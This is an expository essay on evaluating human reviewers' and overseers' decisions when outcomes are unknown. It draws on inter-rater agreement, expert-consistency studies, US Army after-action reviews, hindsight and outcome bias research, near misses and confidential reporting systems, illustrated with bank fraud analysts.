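The catch rates are uncertain because they depend on a handful of violating posts among the approvals. Given sampling error alone, F's rate could plausibly be between 70% and 93%, and G's between 45% and 70%. The platform could narrow these ranges by rechecking more approvals, especially those that look risky, and weighting the results as Stripe did with its released payments.

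Hiding the first decision matters because a reviewer who knows that a colleague removed a post may defer to that colleague or look for reasons to disagree. Reviewers who handle appeals against removals always know the first decision, since only removed posts reach them. Mixing the samples creates a smaller problem, because people tend to see more violations when violations are common, and about 37% of the posts in F's mixed sample are violating, compared with 11% in F's ordinary work. Adding more approved posts would help with this too.

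The second reviewer also makes mistakes. If reviewers wrongly label 2% of harmless posts as violations, they will find six "violations" among 300 harmless posts. That is as many as they found among F's approvals, so F may have missed nothing. Meta sometimes has two people label an item and a third settle any disagreement. If each of the three makes this mistake 2% of the time, independently, the majority will make it only about 0.1% of the time. If their shared training leads them all to make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong as often as a single reviewer.

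### Why agreement isn't truth

Reviewers can agree a great deal while having little to agree about. Two people who each mark 2% of posts as violating at random will agree about 96% of the time, because both approve nearly everything. The usual correction is *Cohen's kappa*, which is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two reviewers each mark 20 of 1,000 posts as violating, and 10 of those posts are the same. They agree on 98% of all the posts, but on only 10 of the 30 that at least one of them marked. Their kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is (0.98 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608), or 0.49.

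Reviewers can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and still be wrong. If nobody on a team speaks a certain dialect, they may all mistake a friendly greeting for an insult. Careful reviewers can also disagree when a rule is vague. Two people may closely read the lyrics of a song about a gang killing and reach different answers about whether it breaks a rule against "glorifying violence". If many reviewers split on the same kind of post, the platform should probably rewrite the rule before it blames a moderator.

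But clearer rules can be worse. A platform could get its reviewers to agree almost perfectly by banning every post that contains a word from a fixed list. Moderators would then remove a victim's post quoting a threat as well as the threat itself, and a second reviewer would confirm both removals. A manager who rewards agreement above all will tend to get rules like this, and moderators who guess what their colleagues would decide.

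### Treating consistent experts as evidence

Second reviews are expensive, and most organisations have only one person's decision on each case. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, try to work out from such records where experts would have agreed. They train a model to predict the decisions, then calculate how much each prediction depends on each expert's past cases. If the model is confident and its prediction depends on many experts' cases, they infer that the experts are consistent. A prediction that depends on only one or two experts may reflect just those people's habits.

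An earlier paper, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, tested a way to fill in missing outcomes using calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports to investigate. The county tracked whether a child was living away from home within two years, but only for the calls that workers chose to investigate. When a model gave a call less than a 5% chance of investigation, the researchers used the workers' shared decision to leave the family alone in place of the missing outcome. This made little difference because few real calls were that clear-cut. It helped much more in partly simulated data, where the researchers had made the workers' confident decisions correct.

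The later paper also uses consistency where an outcome exists but is a poor measure of harm. Workers may consistently investigate a certain kind of case because the child is at risk, even if the family then gets help and the child stays at home. A model trained only on removals to foster care would treat those investigations as mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues improved the model's precision for such cases by training it on the workers' shared judgment instead.

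The experts may still share a mistaken rule. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the observed data alone can't show whether they do, and suggest comparing how the method treats different demographic groups. This comparison might reveal a shared prejudice but can't rule one out.

A bank could use the method to find vetoes that an analyst's colleagues would probably not have made, without paying anyone to review every case. It should look more closely at these vetoes, because the analyst may have been careless or may have been the first to notice a new kind of fraud.

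### Guessing what would have happened

Experts can also try to judge what the missing outcome would have been. When a patient is in a coma after a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support because they expect no recovery. The patient's death then seems to confirm the forecast, whether or not it was right.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 specialists about 1,431 patients at one American centre whose chances of recovery had never been fully tested. Most had died after doctors withdrew life support, and the others after their organs failed or their hearts stopped again. Groups of three or four experts met by video, reviewed the patients' records and brain scans, and separately estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

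In 36% of cases, every expert put the chance below 1%. In 16%, every expert put it at 1% or more, and in the remaining 48% they disagreed about whether it was below 1%. They agreed more about whether the chance was large. In 86% of cases, all of them put it below 10%.

The study's main result is that in 64% of cases, at least one expert saw a chance of 1% or more. That figure depends partly on panel size. If each expert had an independent 30% chance of giving such an answer, at least one would do so 66% of the time on a panel of three and 83% on a panel of five. A 1% chance also doesn't show that the doctors were wrong to stop, since a family may reasonably decline months of intensive care for such a small hope.

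To check the experts, the researchers showed them 34 cases again at least a year later, and the typical answer was the same. They also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. The typical expert gave these patients a better than even chance of recovery, and nobody put the chance at 25% or less. This is reassuring, but an expert who was optimistic about everybody would have passed this second test. It would have been a better test if it had also included some of the 340 patients whose outcomes were known to be poor.

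A harder problem is that the experts could all share the same error. They knew the other patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment from patients who look hopeless. If doctors everywhere are too pessimistic about some group of patients, those patients die and nobody learns that some might have survived. The review was also slow, taking about 40 minutes of expert time per case.

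Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used the experts' estimates to test computer models that predict recovery. They had 1,068 patients with known outcomes (68% recovered) and 1,429 whose outcomes were hidden. They trained some models only on the known outcomes, and trained others to also stay close to the experts' estimates for the hidden ones.

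| Model | Chance of ranking a patient who recovered above one who didn't | Brier penalty on known outcomes | Average gap from experts on hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 88% | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Pulled moderately towards experts | 88% | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Pulled strongly towards experts | 88% | 0.407 | 5 points |

The first model gave the hidden patients far better chances than the experts did. The third came close to the experts by giving almost everybody a low chance, including patients who recovered. Its penalty on the known outcomes is much worse than the 0.218 from predicting 68% for every patient. An auditor who checked only how well the models ranked patients with known outcomes would think the models equally good.

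Nobody can tell which model is right about the patients whose outcomes are hidden. Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as an imperfect reference, so a model that matches those estimates more closely isn't necessarily more accurate. They recommend reporting results for known and hidden outcomes separately instead of combining them into one score.

A bank could do the same with its analysts. Suppose three experienced colleagues separately estimate the chance that each of A's 60 vetoed payments was harmful. If the lowest estimates add up to 12 harmful payments and the highest to 30, A's vetoes were worth between 192 and 570, using the same benefit of 1 and loss of 20 as before. Even the lowest estimates would then support A. If the estimates for B's vetoes add up to between one and five, the vetoes were worth between −39 and 45, so the bank would need other evidence to judge B.

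Before relying on these estimates, the bank should ask the same colleagues to judge some approved payments, including several thefts, without telling them the outcomes. If they can't pick out the thefts, their judgments of the vetoed payments deserve little trust. A good result is weaker evidence that those judgments are reliable, because the thefts in the test looked harmless enough for A to approve, unlike the payments A vetoed.

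## After-action review and judging a decision by what was known

In a *case review*, colleagues judge whether an analyst's veto of a payment was sound, given what the analyst knew or could easily have found out at the time. They don't have to guess what the payment would have done if it had gone through.

Suppose a plumber's invoice arrives with new bank details. An overseer phones the number on file, gets no answer, and blocks the payment. A reviewer can check whether the details had changed, whether the overseer called the right number, and whether such payments are risky enough to block. The answers are the same even if the invoice turns out to be genuine and the plumber complains the next morning about not being paid.

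Reviewers need to consider what an analyst could easily have found out as well as what the analyst knew. Blocking a payment with a 15% risk is the right choice on the evidence in hand, but a phone call would clear most such payments. A reviewer who considered only that evidence would excuse an analyst who never called.

Case review can distinguish A from B even though their records are identical. A's five missed harms all looked ordinary or only slightly off, so A was right to approve them. B decides without reading the evidence. The table assumes that the harmful and harmless actions B decides on show warning signs as often as those A decides on.

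| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harms that looked alarming or odd | 0 of 5 | About 4 of 5 |
| Vetoed actions that looked alarming or odd | 60 of 60 | 2 or 3 of 60 |

Reviewers wouldn't need to read every file. Suppose they check ten random vetoes from each analyst and misread the evidence in one case out of five. If an analyst passes when reviewers find good grounds for at least six of the ten, A will fail about 3% of the time and B will pass about 1% of the time. By comparison, releasing six of A's vetoed payments left an 8% chance that A would look exactly like B.

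As in any second review, though, the reviewers may share A's mistakes, and the bank would need actual outcomes to discover them.

### The US Army's after-action review

The best-known form of case review, the after-action review, comes from the US Army. Morrison and Meliza (1999), in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, trace it partly to the military historian S. L. A. Marshall, who gathered soldiers just after battles in the Second World War and led them as a group through what had happened. They write that the Army wanted to replace the method it had used until the 1970s, in which umpires decided who had won a training battle from such things as the number of attackers and how much noise they made. The senior umpire then lectured the soldiers on their errors, and the soldiers resented it.

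In the mid-1970s the Army began using equipment in training exercises that showed who had hit whom, at first telescopic sights on rifles and numbers on helmets, and later lasers. Soldiers could discuss a mock battle without first arguing about who had been hit. The *after-action review* developed around these exercises.

Garvin (2000), in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, lists the four questions that soldiers discuss:

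- What was the goal?
- What took place?
- What caused it?
- What should we keep or change in future?

Army guidelines give a quarter of the time to the first two questions, a quarter to the third, and half to the last. Garvin observes that groups outside the Army often start with the third and then argue endlessly because they never agreed on the goal or the facts.

According to the U.S. Army's *Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), everyone in a squad or platoon attends its review, while larger units may send only leaders and other key people. A platoon's review takes 30 to 45 minutes. A facilitator asks open questions and lets the soldiers work out what went well or badly. In a formal review, the commander of the opposing force also explains what that side planned and did.

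When a fraud team reviews a real veto, it can't question the thief, who could best say what would have happened without the veto. Planted cases would partly make up for this, because the team could ask whoever forged the invoice how they did it and what they hoped the analyst would overlook.

The Army's guide instructs leaders to tell participants that the review is "not a critique" and doesn't evaluate success or failure. If the group has to discuss one person's mistake, it should preferably say "the platoon leader" instead of the lieutenant's name. The Army reasons that soldiers learn more from mistakes they find themselves, and that people who feel attacked stop talking.

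In an after-action review, soldiers compare what they did with written standards, and commanders use the findings to decide what to practise again. In *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), the Army calls the review a primary tool for assessing training proficiency. The Army uses these reviews to judge how well a unit performs its tasks, but tries not to mark down individuals who admit errors.

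Garvin describes American soldiers in Haiti who were collecting guns from suspected rebel strongholds. After one review they put their dogs at the front, because local people seemed afraid of the dogs. After another they put a woman in charge, and after a third they searched houses instead of stopping people in the street. They collected more guns each time. The soldiers may well have been right about the reasons, but they were in a different village each time, and had no similar village for comparison where they had kept their method the same.

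Army reviews have also tended to neglect why a decision was made, which is the question that matters most for judging an overseer. Morrison and Meliza describe a 1987 analysis of videotaped reviews from six battalion exercises. Participants talked a lot about what had gone wrong and how to correct it, but they seldom asked for or gave the reasons behind a decision.

### Do these reviews improve performance?

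*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 teams and individuals. On average, scores were 0.67 standard deviations higher with a review than without one, or 0.54 when three unusually large results were excluded. The average review lasted about 18 minutes, so the improvement was large for the time spent.

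The paper describes the effect of 0.67 standard deviations as a 25% improvement, which refers to percentile rank rather than scores. If scores follow a bell curve, an average member of the reviewed group would rank at about the 75th percentile of the other group, 25 percentile points above the middle. If trainees average 100 points with a standard deviation of 10, the gain is about seven points.

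Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a larger average effect of 0.79. Besides task performance, this average includes knowledge, teamwork, and attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence (QIC-WD, *After-Action Reviews*, 2021). People who enjoyed a review and felt more confident afterwards would have raised the average even if they worked no better.

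The evidence has other weaknesses. Only six of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples came from real work, where the benefit was 0.56, and the other 40 came from simulations. Many studies did not assign people at random. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found a larger benefit with a facilitator, but only two samples clearly lacked one. Keiser and Arthur instead found that teams did best when they led their own reviews.

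Later experiments have had more modest results. In *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (2022), Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues trained Chilean students to escape from a simulated fire, randomly assigning some to review each attempt and others to read unrelated passages. Eighty-four of the students returned about 12 weeks later. Those who had reviewed their attempts had lost slightly more of their skill and recovered it slightly faster, but neither difference was statistically significant.

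A small trial, *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, found that teamwork improved by similar amounts whether or not a facilitator led the review, though participants rated the facilitated sessions as more effective. Neither group went without a review, so practice alone may explain some of the improvement.

All these studies measure whether people perform better after a review, not whether reviewers judge individuals correctly. A team could blame the wrong person for a failure and still do better next time because everyone had gone over the procedure. A bank can therefore cite this research to justify asking its analysts to discuss their cases, but not to justify dismissing an analyst whom a panel found careless. To test the panel's judgment, the bank would have to give the panel cases in which the bank already knew whether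 the analyst had decided well.

### Knowing how the story ended

Reviewers usually know more than the overseer did, because they know what happened next. Baruch Fischhoff tested how this knowledge affects judgement in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, students read about a war between British and Gurkha forces in 1814 and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told some students nothing about the result and told others that one of the four had occurred, naming a different outcome to each group.

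Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who believed the British had won judged from the same facts that the chance had been 57%. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, they still gave inflated estimates. This is *hindsight bias*, and a manager can't remove it by telling reviewers to ignore the outcome.

Even a modest bias could turn a right decision into an apparent mistake. A's slightly-off payments carried a 3% risk, below the 4.8% threshold, so A was right to approve them. Going from 34% to 57% multiplies the odds by about 2.6. If hindsight did the same to a 3% risk, a reviewer would put it at about 7.5% and conclude that A should have blocked the payment. (The effect may be smaller or larger for rare events.)

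A reviewer can estimate the risk correctly and still judge the decision by its result. *Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2020) describes this *outcome bias* as judging wise decisions harshly when they turn out badly and unwise ones favorably when they turn out well.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments in which students rated other people's medical decisions and gambles. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better, or the person as more competent, when the outcome was good. In one case, a physician recommended heart surgery with an 8% death rate. The students already knew that risk, so they learned from the outcome only whether this patient survived.

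Outside an experiment, a bad outcome can be fair evidence of a bad decision. If a reviewer doesn't know whether an analyst read the file, a theft is some reason to suspect that the analyst didn't. Baron and Hershey gave students the same information as the decision maker, so the students had no such reason to judge by the outcome. A bank can do much the same by giving reviewers the full file.

The first of these experiments had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 and found a bias in the same direction. This time each person saw only one outcome instead of comparing several. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to reproduce a related experiment, in which chance outcomes affected how ethical people thought a decision was.

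Professional reviewers also let outcomes affect how they judge decisions. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which patients had come to harm. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. These reviewers were experienced and were judging their own specialty, so a bank shouldn't expect its senior analysts to do better just because they know the work.

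Baron and Hershey also found that people rated a gambler's choice more highly if the option the gambler had rejected turned out badly. Similarly, if a bank randomly releases a payment that A blocked and it reaches an honest plumber, reviewers may think less of the veto, even though a payment with a 15% risk should turn out harmless 85% of the time.

### Near misses

A *near miss* is a dangerous decision that luck or a later safeguard kept from causing harm. Suppose an analyst approves a large payment to a thief without reading the file, and the payment fails because the thief mistyped the account number. The bank loses nothing, but it could lose money the next time the analyst approves a payment without reading the file.

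In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

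In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than those who didn't. They seemed to find the near misses reassuring, although nothing they had learned justified a lower estimate of the risk. Similarly, an analyst who has approved several invoices without reading them and had no trouble may feel that reading them is unnecessary.

A manager can also learn more about an overseer from near misses than from missed harms, because there may be many more near misses. In an earlier example, a colleague who reviewed large payments stopped three out of four dangerous ones. For every five dangerous payments that got past both people, the colleague would have stopped about 15 that the first analyst had approved. A manager who studied all 20 would have four times as many cases to learn from as one who studied only the five. The first analyst may have been right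 to approve some of the 15, given the second check, so the manager should judge each approval on the evidence rather than just count them.

### Which decisions get an inquiry

Soldiers in Haiti reviewed almost everything they did, whether it went well or badly. Most organisations are more selective. The National Policing Institute's *August* (2025) notes that people often see after-action reviews only as a way to find mistakes after something has gone wrong, and argues that police agencies should review their successes too.

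Reviewing only failures affects overseers especially strongly because their vetoes seldom produce a visible failure. A bank that investigates each known loss will examine five approvals by A and five by B, but none of their 120 vetoes, so it will never see that B had no reason for most of B's vetoes. The investigations will also push the bank towards blocking more. After three thefts from the slightly-off pile, an investigator might reasonably want such payments stopped, even though, as we saw earlier, blocking the whole pile would cost the bank more than it saved.

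The US military's reviews of civilian casualties have the same problem, with far higher stakes. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed about 170 Afghans and 13 American troops at the city's airport, and the strike team believed it was tracking another attacker. The military first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake after journalists investigated.

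The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law, but blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He reported that video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but that viewers could easily miss the child unless they were looking for one. A reviewer who already knew that children had died would look for one.

If the team had called off the strike, there probably wouldn't have been a comparable inquiry. The lack of one would have done no harm in this case, since the driver was an aid worker. But a commander might also call off a strike on a real bomber, and if the bomber struck a week later, people might not connect the two events. Investigating only the strikes that kill civilians can't show whether commanders call off the right strikes.

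Even visible harm may go uncounted if somebody has to report it first. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. They found that about one in five of the American-led coalition's strikes had killed civilians, while the coalition's figures implied one in 157. They worked in only a few areas, so their rate may not hold for the whole country. But they checked strikes that nobody had complained about, and a military that waits for allegations would miss many of the civilian deaths they found.

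### Writing the reasons down first

The simplest protection against hindsight is a note written before anyone knows the outcome. A might write "new bank details, no answer on the phone, 15% risk". The bank's software should save the note with a copy of the file as it stood then, so nobody can later add a warning that arrived on Thursday to the record of a decision made on Tuesday. The bank can also score the recorded probabilities, as discussed earlier.

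Thinking about other possible outcomes has better evidence behind it than the note itself. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Faust and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a patient's history and three possible diagnoses, and told some of them which was correct. Those who also had to write down a reason for each diagnosis showed less hindsight bias. A bank could ask its reviewers to list reasons for approving and for blocking a payment before they give a verdict. Having the analyst do this at the time would be better still, because the reasons could then affect the decision.

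Hiding the outcome from reviewers is a more direct remedy. Caplan's anaesthetists couldn't have reacted to the severity of an injury that the file didn't mention. This differs from a blind second review, which hides the first reviewer's decision, but a bank could hide both. A reviewer would then see only what A saw, estimate the risk and decide, and someone else would compare the result with A's note.

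Hiding the outcome does little good if the bank sends reviewers only cases that ended badly, because they can guess the outcome of each one. The bank should also include randomly chosen vetoes and uneventful approvals. If it adds 45 of these to A's five missed harms, only one file in ten will have ended badly, and reviewers will have little reason to assume that any particular file did. The bank should use only the random files to calculate how often A decides well, since the five missed harms were chosen because they ended badly.

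### Rewarding good paperwork

One objection is that overseers will get better at writing reasons without getting better at making decisions. B could veto a payment without reading it and type "unusual payee" as the reason. If B's manager prefers long notes, B could paste in a paragraph instead.

Reviews can become a formality. AOKM's *After Action Reviews*, an Army fact sheet, quotes the management writer Peter Senge's complaint that companies reduce the practice to "a sterile technique". The fact sheet asks readers whether they hold reviews only because somebody expects them to.

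A forecasting tournament offers some evidence on how serious this problem is. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be judged on their accuracy, their reasoning, or both for ten months. Forecasters judged on accuracy did better than those judged on reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those judged on reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped other people. Judging forecasters on both produced more accurate forecasts than judging reasoning alone, and more useful sharing than judging accuracy alone.

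This is a good reason to use outcomes wherever they exist, as they do for approved payments. It's a weaker argument against reviewing the reasons for vetoes, because the tournament's organisers eventually learned the outcomes of the cases they scored. A bank that judged only by outcomes could not assess most of A's and B's vetoes.

A bank can make empty reasons harder to write by asking for facts that a reviewer can check. A reviewer can check "Called the number on file at 2:10, no answer", but "Suspicious" gives them little to check. The bank could also give a reviewer five notes and five files to match. A's notes should be easy to match, but "unusual payee" would fit almost any of B's files. Matching would expose copied notes, but not a specific and honest note that gives a bad reason.

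The bank should also keep the note short. Two lines on each of 1,000 payments may be a sensible use of an analyst's time, but a page on each would leave little time to phone customers. The bank might ask for full reasons only on vetoes, doubtful approvals, and a random sample of the rest.

### Candour when reviews become grades

Much of what a manager wants to know about an overseer's decisions comes from the overseer. Only the overseer can say, "I was behind, so I approved the last 30 without opening them." People admit such things more readily when they don't expect to be punished.

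Garvin reports that soldiers' admissions in a review stay out of their personnel evaluations, and that facilitators promise "no report cards". But one officer told Garvin that hiding facts or being less than completely honest had recently become "death to your career". The Army therefore tried to protect people who admitted mistakes and penalise those who concealed them, which only works if soldiers believe it will do both.

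Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded performance appraisals from their analysis because they define a debrief as a learning exercise. They cite research on appraisals showing that raters are usually less accurate when they know administrative decisions depend on their ratings. The people under review become more defensive and share less. If a bank uses its learning reviews to grade people, it therefore can't assume it will keep the benefits found in the meta-analyses, and the grades may also be inaccurate.

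Near misses are especially easy to hide because often only the overseer involved knows about them. Suppose overseer A reports 15 and overseer B reports none. A manager who counts the 15 against A will learn about fewer next year, and will probably mistake the drop for progress.

American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to an agency that can't punish them. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, while the Federal Aviation Administration has the power to impose penalties. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Analysts can use the reports to find hazards, but because reporting is voluntary, they can't use them to calculate how often pilots make mistakes or which airline makes the most.

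A bank could similarly hold two kinds of review. For grading, outside reviewers would read a random sample of files without knowing the outcomes, and A would not need to confess anything. For learning, the analysts would meet without their manager to discuss near misses and doubtful vetoes, and pass on only the changes they recommend. The bank would have to say in advance which admissions it can't keep private, such as taking a bribe. It would also have to accept that the learning meetings will sometimes produce evidence it wanted for grading but won't see.
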